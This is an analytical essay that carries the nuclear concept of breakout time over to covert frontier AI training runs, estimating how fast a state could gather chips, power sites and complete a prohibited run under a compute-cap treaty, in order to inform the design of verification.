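# Breakout Time and Detection Lag for Covert Frontier AI Training Runs

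## Breakout time in the Iran nuclear deal and its use for AI

Breakout time is the time a state needs to get from its first prohibited step to the prohibited result. The term comes from nuclear arms control, where the result is enough fissile material (the uranium or plutonium that explodes) for one weapon. It became a standard measure during the talks that produced the 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six other powers, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA). American negotiators wanted to keep Iran about a year away from having enough uranium for a bomb, so that other governments would have time to notice a violation and stop it.

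The same reasoning applies to an agreement that limits how large an AI system a state may train, and a September 2026 proposal for a pause in AI development builds on it. Here, the breakout time is how long a cheating state would need to gather computer chips and train the forbidden system. The detection lag runs from the first prohibited step until monitors are confident of a violation, and the response time runs from then until an action stops the violation. Detection is timely if the detection lag and response time together fit within the breakout time. Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, made a similar argument about the nuclear case in *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*, a Washington Institute fact sheet he wrote shortly before the deal. He argued that a breakout time has to cover both detection and action,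 and that administrative delays and disputes could easily use up several months of it.

### Working out the year

Natural uranium is 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that a bomb needs, while weapons-grade uranium is about 90 per cent. Centrifuges raise the proportion by spinning uranium hexafluoride gas and repeatedly drawing off the slightly lighter part. Engineers measure the effort this takes in separative work units (SWU). To estimate breakout time, analysts essentially divide the SWU needed for one bomb by the SWU that the state's centrifuges deliver in a year.

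By convention, the IAEA counts one bomb's worth of uranium as a "significant quantity", the approximate amount at which it can no longer rule out the possibility that a nuclear explosive could be made. For highly enriched uranium, the 2022 edition of the IAEA safeguards glossary sets this at 25 kg of uranium-235, which includes an allowance for losses in manufacture. Many accounts, including the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020), shorten this to 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, but the figure counts only the uranium-235. At 90 per cent enrichment, the metal containing it weighs nearly 28 kg.

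Heinonen estimated that producing one significant quantity from natural uranium takes about 5,000 SWU. Iran's first-generation centrifuge, the IR-1, had been delivering between 0.75 and 1 SWU a year. The deal, annexed to UN Security Council *Resolution 2231* (2015), allowed Iran to enrich with 5,060 of these machines for ten years. Enriching enough uranium for one bomb would take them about twelve months at 1 SWU each per year, or nearly sixteen months at 0.75.

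That sum leaves out any uranium that Iran has already enriched, which matters a great deal because most of the work comes early. Of every thousand atoms in natural uranium, seven are uranium-235. Reaching 3.5 per cent means removing about 800 of the others, and going from there to 90 per cent means removing fewer than 200 more. These figures ignore losses, but the proportions are about right. A state with a large stock of reactor-grade uranium has therefore already done most of the enrichment work, openly and legally.

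The Wisconsin Project's *Iran's Nuclear Potential Before the Implementation of the Nuclear Agreement* does this calculation for Iran's inventory in autumn 2015. The Wisconsin Project assumes a smaller bomb than the IAEA does, with a 16 kg core. Enriching the uranium for such a bomb takes about 4,000 SWU starting from natural uranium, but only 955 SWU starting from 1,053 kg of gas enriched to 3.5 per cent. Iran's centrifuges had averaged 0.79 SWU a year each. The outer columns of the table give the Wisconsin Project's results. The middle column is simple arithmetic on the same figures for a state that first uses the 300 kg of low-enriched gas the deal allowed, saving about 870 SWU, and then continues with natural uranium.

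| IR-1 centrifuges at work | Natural uranium only | 300 kg of low-enriched gas, then natural uranium | Ample low-enriched gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 (running in October 2015) | 6.8 months | 5.3 months | 1.6 months |
| 6,104 (all that the deal let Iran install) | 10 months | 7.8 months | 2.4 months |
| 5,060 (all that the deal let Iran enrich with) | 12 months | 9.4 months | 2.9 months |

Negotiators were instructed to lengthen Iran's breakout time to one year and hold it there for a decade or more. They could relax one limit if they tightened another, as Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020) explains. Cutting only the centrifuges, from 9,000 to 5,060, would have lengthened breakout time from 1.6 months to 2.9, and cutting only the uranium stockpile would have lengthened it to 5.3. Iran then held about 8,300 kg of low-enriched uranium gas, enough for seven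 bombs, so the deal had to cut both. It also capped enrichment at 3.67 per cent for fifteen years. The 300 kg of gas that Iran could keep contains only about 7.4 kg of uranium-235, less than a third of a significant quantity.

With both limits in place, the table gives nine to ten months, which is short of the official year. The gap depends mostly on how much uranium a bomb is assumed to need. Using the IAEA's larger quantity with the same measured output gives about twelve and a half months, but assuming a full 1 SWU per machine brings that back below ten. "About a year" is therefore a fair estimate, give or take a few months. Heinonen, working from the 6,500 machines then under discussion and a 500 kg stock, got seven to eight months, and said it was important to know what parameters Washington had used. The deal itself doesn't mention the year. As the Congressional Research Service's *Iran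 and Nuclear Weapons Production* points out, the text caps equipment and material, and officials derived the year from those caps.

Before the deal, the official estimate was far lower. In October 2013, a senior State Department official estimated breakout time at two to three months, according to the Congressional Research Service. Iran was then running more than 10,000 IR-1 centrifuges. It also had about 200 kg of uranium hexafluoride gas enriched to 20 per cent, nearly enough for a bomb if enriched further, according to the Arms Control Association. Enriching uranium to 20 per cent takes around nine-tenths of the effort needed to reach 90 per cent.

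### Overt dash and covert breakout

Every figure so far describes an overt dash, in which the state expels or ignores inspectors and uses its declared plants to produce weapons-grade material. Nobody expects this to be hard to detect. Heinonen thought that inspectors would need two weeks at worst to detect it, and that the IAEA's board would need another one or two weeks to act.

In a covert breakout, the state works at hidden sites or secretly misuses declared ones. Nuclear analysts call this "sneakout" and mostly consider it the more likely route. US intelligence agencies judged that Iran, if it ever decided to build weapons, would more likely use secret facilities, according to the Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations*. The Congressional Research Service agrees, because the IAEA would almost certainly detect the use of known sites. Breakout time is therefore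 an awkward measure, since it is based on the use of known sites, which a cheater would probably avoid.

An entirely secret programme would take much longer than a year, because it starts with neither machines nor material. The worrying cases combine known and secret plants. Heinonen described a state that enriches uranium to a low level in a known plant, then moves it to a small undeclared one for the last stage. By the Wisconsin Project's figures, about 1,200 IR-1 centrifuges could do the remaining 955 SWU in a year, as could fewer than 200 of the more advanced IR-2m, rated at 5 SWU a year each. But the state would need roughly a tonne of low-enriched gas to feed them, and the deal left Iran with 300 kg. The stock limit therefore guarded against the covert route as well as the overt one.

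Concealment also reduces the time left to respond, because inspectors must first confirm a violation. They often do this by swabbing surfaces for traces of enriched uranium. Heinonen estimated that results would take at least two months, and that a second set of samples and Iran's explanations would take another month. Given the breakout times he had calculated, that left three or four months to act. He also warned of a "creep-out", in which a state exceeds a limit so gradually that no single step seems serious enough to justify a crisis.

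### How the IAEA ties inspections to conversion times

The IAEA built a similar comparison into its inspection schedule long before the Iran talks. It starts from conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn a given material into the metal parts of a bomb. The estimates are deliberately pessimistic and assume that the state already has every facility it needs, has rehearsed the process with dummy material, and has the rest of the bomb ready. The 2001 edition of the IAEA glossary gives 7 to 10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium already in metal form, 1 to 3 weeks for their pure compounds, 1 to 3 months for material still in spent reactor fuel, and 3 to 12 months for low-enriched or natural uranium.

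Detection time, the glossary continues, should correspond approximately to conversion time. Hence the IAEA's timeliness goals, which set how often inspectors must check that nothing has gone missing:

- one month for material that a state could put straight into a bomb (in the jargon, "unirradiated direct use material");
- three months for the same material in irradiated fuel;
- one year for material that needs further enrichment or a spell in a reactor.

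For plutonium metal, the monthly inspection interval is longer than the IAEA's estimated conversion time, so someone who took the metal the day after an inspection could finish making weapon parts well before the next one. A scheduled inspection could also miss the theft. In its statistical accounting, the agency uses detection probabilities of 90 per cent where it wants a high level and 20 per cent where it accepts a low one, and it usually limits the probability of a false alarm to 5 per cent or less. It may also lengthen its timeliness goals in a country where it has concluded that no undeclared material exists. According to the 2022 edition of the IAEA glossary, the agency now adapts its safeguards to each state, but the conversion times in the glossary are unchanged.

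An AI agreement could borrow the IAEA's order of reasoning. The IAEA first estimates how fast a cheater could finish from each starting point, then decides how often to inspect.

### Criticisms of the measure

The most common criticism of breakout time is that it leaves out the time needed to build a weapon. A state with enough enriched gas must then turn it into metal, shape a core, assemble the device and fit it to a missile. Former US officials have estimated that this takes about a year, the Arms Control Association reports, and a leaked Israeli assessment of June 2020 gave six months for the material but two years for the bomb. Politicians who treat breakout time as the time to a bomb make the danger look nearer than it is, and may convince themselves that a military strike is needed. Defenders of the metric reply that it ends with enrichment because that is the last stage outsiders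 can measure. Enrichment is slow and bulky, while weapon-making can go on in places that are much easier to hide. That seems to me a good reason to use breakout time for planning inspections, but not for describing how close a state is to having a weapon.

Critics also call the estimates a worst case. Analysts assume that the state devotes all its resources to one bomb and that nothing goes wrong, but in practice centrifuges break and take time to reconfigure. It is also hard to see why a government would risk sanctions or war for a single untested device. A breakout aimed at several would take longer and give monitors more chances to detect it.

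Other critics have argued that the official one-year estimate was too long. Kuperman thought it laughable that Iran would break out with only its permitted 5,060 centrifuges and leave some 14,000 others in storage. Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal* accepts this point but argues that installing, balancing and spinning up thousands of machines takes considerable time. The Institute for Science and International Security's *The Nuclear Deal in Charts, Assuming a Revived Nuclear Deal* makes a narrower but stronger criticism. US officials excluded about 1,000 stored IR-2m centrifuges from their twelve-month estimate because they thought Iran would not redeploy them, but Iran did so relatively quickly after 2018.

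Breakout time measures capacity and does not indicate intent. Between May 2019 and June 2020, Iran exceeded one limit of the deal after another, and estimates of its breakout time fell from twelve months to between three and six. Yet Iran notified the IAEA of each step in advance, and the US State Department still assessed that Iran was not working on a weapon. The Arms Control Association interprets these steps as bargaining over sanctions.

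Hidden sites are the most serious gap, and the defence of the deal on this point rests on its monitoring terms, which the one-year figure does not reflect. Inspectors were to monitor Iran's production of uranium ore concentrate for 25 years and its centrifuge rotors and bellows for 20, so a secret plant would need a secret supply of both. The historical record gives this defence some support. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no known major failure by the strongest version of the IAEA's system, whereas an earlier version that concentrated on declared plants repeatedly missed undeclared ones. However, a plant that nobody has found would not appear in this record.

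### What became of the deal

The United States left the deal in May 2018, and Iran gradually stopped observing its limits and cut back the monitoring. By March 2022, the State Department's estimate of breakout time was down to as little as one week. In May 2025, the Pentagon's intelligence agency put it at "probably less than one week", according to the Congressional Research Service in April 2026. Officials thought that a return to every limit in the deal would no longer restore the full year, because Iran had learned to run better centrifuges and would keep that knowledge even if inspectors sealed its machines or shipped out its uranium.

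In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, reported on 19 November 2026 that the strikes had destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, that Iran had not let inspectors back into the bombed sites since, and that its highly enriched uranium remained unaccounted for. Nuclear facilities came under attack again in a war that began on 28 February 2026, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). Since February the IAEA has made on-site checks only at the Bushehr power plant. Its board reported Iran to the UN Security Council in September, according to Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*, while Iran, Russia and China maintain that full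 inspections must wait until attacks and threats end. The Congressional Research Service says the deal "effectively is no longer in force".

As a result, nobody outside Iran can now calculate its breakout time with any confidence. The calculation requires the number of working centrifuges and the size of the enriched uranium stockpile, and both figures came from inspectors.

### The terms of the AI problem

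A modern AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Developers set the weights through training, in which software runs the model on enormous amounts of text or other data and adjusts the weights little by little to bring the outputs closer to a target. One complete training process is called a training run. A run consists almost entirely of simple arithmetic operations, each called a FLOP, and the total number of FLOP measures the size of the run.

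Thousands of specialised chips, linked together in a data centre, do this arithmetic. The usual unit of capacity is the H100-equivalent (H100e), named after a chip from the American company Nvidia that can perform about 990 trillion FLOP a second at its peak. Real runs achieve only part of that peak, a share known as utilisation. When training ends, the developer has a file of weights.

A compute cap is an agreed limit on the FLOP used in one training run or on the chips held in one place. A declared site is a data centre that its government has reported to the monitors and opened to their checks. A covert site holds AI chips that no one has reported to the monitors. No agreement capping AI training was known to be in force in October 2026. Estimates of AI breakout time therefore come from models, with no inspection record comparable to the decade of reports that supported the figure of 0.79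 SWU for the IR-1 centrifuge.

The division has the same form as the nuclear one. The FLOP of the prohibited run replace the separative work, and the chips replace the centrifuges. Utilisation, like the IR-1's measured output, accounts for the gap between the machines' theoretical and actual performance. For a state that still has to obtain and house its chips, breakout time also includes the time that takes.

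### What carries over to AI, and what does not

The best argument for the analogy is that large training runs depend on a scarce physical input that inspectors can count. Baker focused on industrial-scale training for this reason and concluded that the main foreseeable verification problems could be reduced to a level that nuclear arms control has managed before. For example, governments would have to disclose the locations of their data centres, but nearly all states have disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union even exchanged the locations of nuclear weapon bases.

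His optimism depends on engineers first developing ways to check chips that protect users' secrets at an acceptable cost, and on states setting up a limited inspection system early so that they can tighten it later. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looked for an AI counterpart to each of 24 IAEA tools. The counterpart to the itemised list of nuclear material is an inventory of the hardware in a data centre, which a breakout calculation needs. Krawec rated the inventory low in feasibility for now because it requires a central body with the power to demand the information, and no such body exists yet.

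A cap on AI chips would differ greatly from the limits on Iran's centrifuges. Iran gave up most of its centrifuges with little civilian disruption, since Russia had a contract to fuel its only power reactor, whereas a cap on chips would disrupt an industry that uses them every day. Many states and companies also already hold AI chips, so monitors would have to establish where those chips are before tracking new ones could reassure them much.

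Unlike enriched uranium, model weights can be copied. The deal required Iran to sell or dilute any enriched uranium it held above 300 kg. No comparable remedy exists for weights, because a government that hands over or deletes a file may have kept another copy. A trained model can also go into use soon after the run ends, whereas a state with enough enriched uranium for a bomb still needs months or more to build the weapon, and other states can intervene during that time. Late discovery is therefore worse in the AI case, and a one-year breakout time would provide less safety than it did with Iran.

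The threshold used to calculate breakout time is also less stable for AI than for uranium. Physics determines roughly how much uranium a bomb needs, and the IAEA's figure of 25 kg is the same in its 2001 and 2022 glossaries. A FLOP threshold is only a proxy for what a model can do, and Baker notes that it would need updating as better algorithms achieve the same capabilities with less compute. Capable models, unlike centrifuges, can also help their developers find those algorithms, which speeds further progress. The breakout time set when an agreement is signed could therefore shrink each year even if everyone complied.

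## Assembling the chips and a site to run them

To train a model above a compute cap in secret, a state needs chips that monitors aren't watching and somewhere with enough electricity to run them. How long it takes to get both depends mostly on what the state already owns when the agreement takes effect. Earlier preparations don't count towards breakout time because the agreement doesn't prohibit anything before then. A government that has quietly put chips aside can sign, submit a false declaration and have its hardware ready the same day. Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium gave it a similar head start.

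The state could get its chips by holding some back before the agreement starts, diverting them from declared sites, smuggling them in, or making them in secret.

### Chips held back before the agreement

Ownership records set a rough ceiling on how many chips a state could hold back. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, start from a public dataset of 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Its compilers matched 15.7 million to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.12 million to China. They attributed the remaining 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further research would account for much of this remainder, leaving roughly a million chips unexplained. One government is unlikely to hold them all, so the largest hidden cluster should be smaller than that. The ceiling is loose, though, because ownership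 records don't establish where the chips are.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group around Daniel Kokotajlo, made a more specific estimate for *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario it published in July 2026. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to move nearly all their AI chips into data centres that the other side's auditors can inspect. A supplement considers a competent Chinese effort to divert chips, starting one year before the deal. According to readers who have quoted the supplement online, the group estimates that China could obtain 0.1 to 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute (an 80 per cent interval) by the start of the deal without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The median is about 1.5 million H100e, which does not account for the chance that the effort is discovered later.

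Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) outlines how the two governments could locate existing AI chips. Most are in giant data centres that use as much electricity as whole power plants produce, so the governments can find those first. They then trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that makes most advanced chips. The forecasters expect this to locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips. The missing 1.5 per cent is roughly the top of the interval, so it is better read as a cautious planning figure than a best guess.

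One branch of the scenario follows a Chinese project with about 500,000 H100e. In a reply to readers, the AI Futures Project compared this with about 200 million H100e worldwide at the start of 2029. The project would have 0.25% of the world's compute, which is well inside the interval and a third of the median.

These numbers are the judgements of a few forecasters, who had different intuitions about covert projects while writing and still describe themselves as very uncertain. The numbers also depend on the United States doing its part competently. Assuming a year's head start seems reasonable, though perhaps a little generous to the monitors, because governments often see an arms agreement coming more than a year ahead.

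The number of chips this interval represents depends on when the deal starts. If the world has 200 million H100e, 0.1 to 1.4 per cent is 200,000 to 2.8 million. At the end of 2025 the world had only about 20 million, and the same percentages would be 20,000 to 280,000. A FLOP cap is an absolute limit, so a cheater's ability to break it depends on the number of chips, not the percentage. A cheater could hide far fewer chips under an early agreement, unless monitors who had less time to prepare also missed a larger share.

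Hidden chips wear out, too. One reader's objection to the AI Futures Project was that most AI chips probably fail after about five years of use, which would badly hurt a project that couldn't replace them. If that is right, it matters a great deal in the scenario, where the covert project runs for more than a decade, but it would hardly affect a state that wanted to finish one prohibited run within months.

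### Diversion from declared sites

Declared sites hold by far the most chips. Five large cloud and internet companies own over two-thirds of the world's AI compute, according to *Our latest work*, a page of findings from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the AI industry. If one per cent of the chips these companies held at the end of 2025 went missing, the loss would be more than 130,000 H100e.

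A gap on this scale may already have occurred. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at the company's sites. The difference of 50,000 chips is equivalent to about 111,000 H100e, because most of them are a newer type, each equivalent to two or more H100s. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) includes the case among its allegations of smuggling, though nobody has shown that the missing chips went to China.

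The best time to move declared chips would be at the start of an agreement. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher and colleagues (2025) think that the parties could locate large data centres within days or weeks. Moving the chips into monitored centres could take longer, since the parties might first have to build more space. Until then, monitors would know about many chips they did not yet control. The draft treaty reduces this problem by letting large data centres stay where they are, under private ownership, if they accept monitoring.

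Once monitoring is in place, diversion becomes much harder. The regime that Koopmanschap and Barten describe puts every AI chip in a facility with resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, and instruments that measure power use and network traffic. If the inspectors are still unsure what the chips are doing, they can have the power cut. Koopmanschap and Barten judge this technically sufficient, but they leave aside whether governments and companies would accept it. A state could perhaps still remove a few chips from such a facility, but it couldn't remove tens of thousands without the inspectors knowing. Since it would be detected anyway, it might as well expel the inspectors.

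An overt dash of that kind requires no assembly, because the chips are already installed, connected and powered. The same is true if the state secretly uses its declared chips for a prohibited run without moving them. In both cases the breakout time is just the length of the training run, and the state can use far more chips than it could hide.

### Smuggling

American export controls have led to extensively documented chip smuggling. The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate is about a third of the AI compute in China and 3 per cent of the world's.

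Epoch AI's researchers estimated this figure in two ways. First, they collected twelve alleged smuggling cases from indictments and investigative journalism, involving about 157,000 chips in total, or 282,000 H100e. They lowered this total because some allegations may be false and some of the chips may never have reached China, then raised it to account for undiscovered smuggling. Second, they multiplied the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024 they assumed 38 to 150 dealers, each selling 200 to 12,000 chips a year, and added an allowance for buyers who don't use dealers. The case-based method gave a median of about 530,000 H100e and the dealer-based method about 700,000. The published estimate blends the two, with more weight on the case-based method.

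The most uncertain input is the share of smuggling that comes to light. The researchers used a median of 25 per cent, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, and a range of 10 to 80 per cent (though one of their notes gives 10 to 60). Megaspeed and one other case account for about nine-tenths of the H100e in the list of documented cases. In the other case, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, but they explicitly allege in the indictment only that $510 million worth of servers reached China.

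Combining the two approaches also narrows the interval, which is harder to justify because some of the same chips probably appear in both. Epoch AI's estimate is also not independent of two earlier ones. Grunewald and Fist, at the Center for a New American Security, put the 2024 total at 140,000 chips, and Epoch AI's model of the dealers borrows heavily from their work. The newsletter ChinaTalk started from their figure and arrived at 452,000 H100e for 2024 and 2025 together. The three estimates establish only a rough size, somewhere in the hundreds of thousands.

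Epoch AI's median estimates are that smugglers delivered about 159,000 H100e in 2024 and 480,000 in 2025. At the 2025 rate of 40,000 a month, smuggling in 10,000 H100e takes about a week, 100,000 takes two and a half months, and 500,000 takes just over a year.

No single buyer received anything close to that amount, however. One dealer told reporters that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips from him at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000. The Cipher Brief reports that a Houston businessman and his company pleaded guilty to exporting or trying to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, but Epoch AI counts only 1,776 chips from that case as having reached China. A state that wanted 100,000 H100e would need dozens of networks of that size, or one on the scale that prosecutors allege at Supermicro.

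These rates are hard to apply to a treaty. China had not agreed to the American controls, no inspectors were looking for the chips inside the country, and selling them there was legal. Sellers advertised so openly that American reporters found between 70 and 100 of them in 2024. Traders could also buy chips lawfully in other countries and then redirect them. Under the kind of agreement that Koopmanschap and Barten discuss, monitors would follow each new chip from the factory to a controlled site, and the parties would normally refuse any transfer outside the system. Small thefts in transit would remain possible, but a trade of 40,000 H100e a month looks very unlikely. However, the smugglers were private traders working for profit, and a government could spend more, use its intelligence services and protect the people involved.

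The export-control record is a better guide to what a state might already have when it signs. Smuggled chips are missing from official import records, and a government could leave them out of its declaration. But it would first have to collect them from the many companies that now own them and are presumably using them.

Epoch AI's 3 per cent is also well above the 0.1 to 1.4 per cent in *AI 2040*. *AI 2040* estimates only what one government could gather without being detected, whereas Epoch AI's median includes chips that have already appeared in public allegations. Subtracting the 282,000 H100e in those allegations leaves about 380,000, a little under 2 per cent of the world's stock, which is fairly close to the *AI 2040* range. The subtraction is crude, because some of the alleged chips may never have arrived.

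### Unreported production

A secret factory is the least plausible source of frontier AI chips for now, because making them depends on very few companies. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) produce the high-bandwidth memory, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest circuits. A hidden factory would need all of this, and Koopmanschap and Barten consider one infeasible today and probably for the coming years.

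China is trying to reproduce the hardest part, the EUV machine. A reader responding to the AI Futures Project cited a Reuters report that former ASML engineers had completed a prototype in China in 2025. It had not yet produced working chips, which the Chinese government was aiming for by 2028. The reader estimated that China had been working on the problem since about 2019, and that it takes nearly a decade even with state support and experienced engineers. China would presumably declare the resulting factory, and a secret one would take at least as long.

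A known factory could also under-report its output, though at present this would hide only a modest number of chips. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had legally imported or made a little over 1.1 million H100e by the end of 2025. About 220,000 of that came from the H20, an imported chip that Nvidia designed to comply with the export rules. Even if Chinese factories had made all the rest, hiding a tenth of it over several years would have provided less than 100,000 H100e. That amount will rise as China's chip industry grows, and preventing under-reporting would require inspectors in the factories.

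A lower cap would make secret production easier, because a prohibited run would need fewer or simpler chips. Koopmanschap and Barten still expect a hidden factory to be larger and easier to find than the hidden data centre it supplied.

### Power and buildings

10,000 H100e draw about 10 megawatts (MW), by Koopmanschap and Barten's figures. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) gives about 6 MW for 5,000 H100s, slightly more per chip. It also cites a trend in which the work chips do per watt increases by a factor of about 1.6 each year. The table scales these power figures in proportion, and its last two columns show the same computing capacity on chips two and four years ahead of the H100 on that trend.

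| Computing capacity | H100 chips | Chips two years ahead | Chips four years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 10–12 MW | 4–5 MW | 1.5–2 MW |
| 100,000 H100e | 100–120 MW | 39–47 MW | 15–18 MW |
| 500,000 H100e | 500–600 MW | 195–235 MW | 76–92 MW |

A chip's energy efficiency is fixed when it is made, so chips hoarded in 2025 will need as much power to run in 2029 as they did when new. A state that waits and hides newer chips instead gets the same computing capacity with much less power.

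The state probably doesn't need to build a new site for 10,000 H100e. Koopmanschap and Barten put the floor area at about 2,000 square metres. They cite an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide already draw more than 10 MW, which is probably too low because it omits many Chinese and corporate ones. Other industries, such as cryptocurrency mining, also have large power connections. The United States alone has 137 known cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of over 10,000 MW, and individual mines reach 500 MW. A mine would need new cooling and networking to train an AI model, but it would already have the power connection.

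A project of 500,000 H100e could occupy one site or a hundred sites of 5,000 each. Scher and Thiergart think that many existing data centres have enough power for a cluster of 5,000 chips, and that a state that already had the chips could probably hide each cluster. They consider setting up hundreds of megawatts in secret "non-trivial" but feasible, and conclude that monitors should focus more on tracking chips than on finding buildings. Splitting the chips across many sites makes training harder, so a state that saves time on construction may lose some of it during the run.

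New sites take anywhere from a few months to several years to build. The fastest well-known case is Colossus in Memphis, where xAI says it installed the first 100,000 H100s in 122 days in 2024, using an existing factory building. Gigawatt-scale projects are slower. Stargate, the $500 billion programme that OpenAI and its partners announced in January 2025, had 0.3 gigawatts running at Abilene, Texas, by spring 2026, with six more American sites under construction. Epoch AI projects that Stargate will pass 9 gigawatts by 2029. These companies built openly and could buy from any supplier. A government building in secret could skip planning disputes, but it would have fewer suppliers and contractors to choose from and seems unlikely to be faster overall.

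The state can collect chips and prepare a site at the same time, so the slower task determines the delay. Suppose it starts from nothing after the agreement comes into force and somehow obtains all smuggled chips, at the 2025 rate. It would have 100,000 H100e in two and a half months, then wait another month and a half for its site if it built as fast as xAI. Collecting 500,000 H100e would take just over a year. If monitors tracked new chips from the factory, collecting either number would take much longer, perhaps by years. A state that entered the agreement with a stockpile of chips and an empty building with a working power connection would need only the time to install the machines, or no time if they were already installed.

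## How long the prohibited training run takes

Once a state has its chips installed and powered, a simple division gives the length of the training run:

training time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × peak speed × utilisation)

A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 H100e would take about 29 days at 40 per cent utilisation. Each H100e can perform 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second at peak, so 100,000 of them at that utilisation perform about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a second and finish the run in about 2.5 million seconds. Twice as many chips would halve the time if utilisation stayed the same.

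The total FLOP is roughly six times the number of weights in use multiplied by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) the model is trained on. A model with 100 billion weights, trained on 10 trillion tokens, therefore needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Many developers keep these details secret, so researchers have to estimate the total from other clues, such as cost. For example, Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet took 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, based on company comments suggesting that training cost a few tens of millions of dollars. The true figure could be anywhere from 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁶.

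The chip's specifications give its peak speed, which depends on the number format. The usual H100 figure is for 16-bit arithmetic, and the chip is about twice as fast with less precise 8-bit numbers. A run that could use 8-bit arithmetic throughout, at the same utilisation, would take about half as long.

Utilisation is the least certain term. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another, and the share of time lost depends on the hardware and the engineers' skill. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15 to 35 per cent utilisation for the main training phase on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, uses 30 to 40 per cent. He equates a run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP with 100,000 H100s working for four months, which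 implies utilisation of about 29 per cent. At 40 per cent, the same run would take less than three months.

### Run times at 40 per cent utilisation

The table uses 16-bit speeds and 40 per cent utilisation. That is towards the upper end of these assumptions, so the times are fairly short, which is sensible for monitors who don't want a run to finish sooner than they expected. At 20 per cent utilisation, the times double.

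| Size of run | 1,000 H100e | 10,000 H100e | 100,000 H100e | 500,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 29 days | 2.9 days | 7 hours | 1.4 hours |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 9.6 months | 29 days | 2.9 days | 14 hours |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 8 years | 9.6 months | 29 days | 5.8 days |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 40 years | 4 years | 4.8 months | 29 days |

In an overt dash, a country using a million declared H100e at 40 per cent utilisation would finish a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in about two weeks. A covert site with 100,000 H100e would take nearly five months. Few countries could make such a dash, since even China had fewer than 2 million H100e at the end of 2025. The chips would probably also be spread across several data centres, which makes 40 per cent utilisation harder to reach, but even at 20 per cent the run would take about a month.

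### Where known models fall

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate. A state with 10,000 H100e could repeat a run of that size in about two months, or in six days with 100,000. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al.) lists lower figures for some later models whose weights are public, including 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-V3, about 4 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10²⁴ for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. Repeating the gpt-oss-120B run would take about two weeks on 10,000 H100e.

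The first model in Epoch AI's data to pass 10²⁶ FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. Epoch estimates 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Claude Opus 4 but marks the estimate as speculative. Its largest figure is about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for Grok 4, which is the bottom row of the table. A covert project with 500,000 H100e, as in one branch of *AI 2040*, could match that in a month.

There seem to be only informal guesses about the training compute of closed models released in 2026. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that trend continued, the largest runs a year after Grok 4 would have needed about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or nearly five months on 500,000 H100e. This estimate is an extrapolation, not a figure for a known run.

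Epoch AI attributes about a third of the increase in training compute since 2018 to longer runs, and thinks runs could stop getting longer around 2027. A cheater has more reason than a company to keep the run short, since every extra week gives monitors another chance to find the site.

### Caps in published proposals

The lowest proposed cap comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues for halting progress towards superintelligence. Its draft agreement, by Scher and colleagues, prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for those above 10²² FLOP. It also prohibits more than 10²³ FLOP of further training on models that existed before the agreement. In mid-2025, 50 to 100 existing models had been trained with more compute than the main cap allows.

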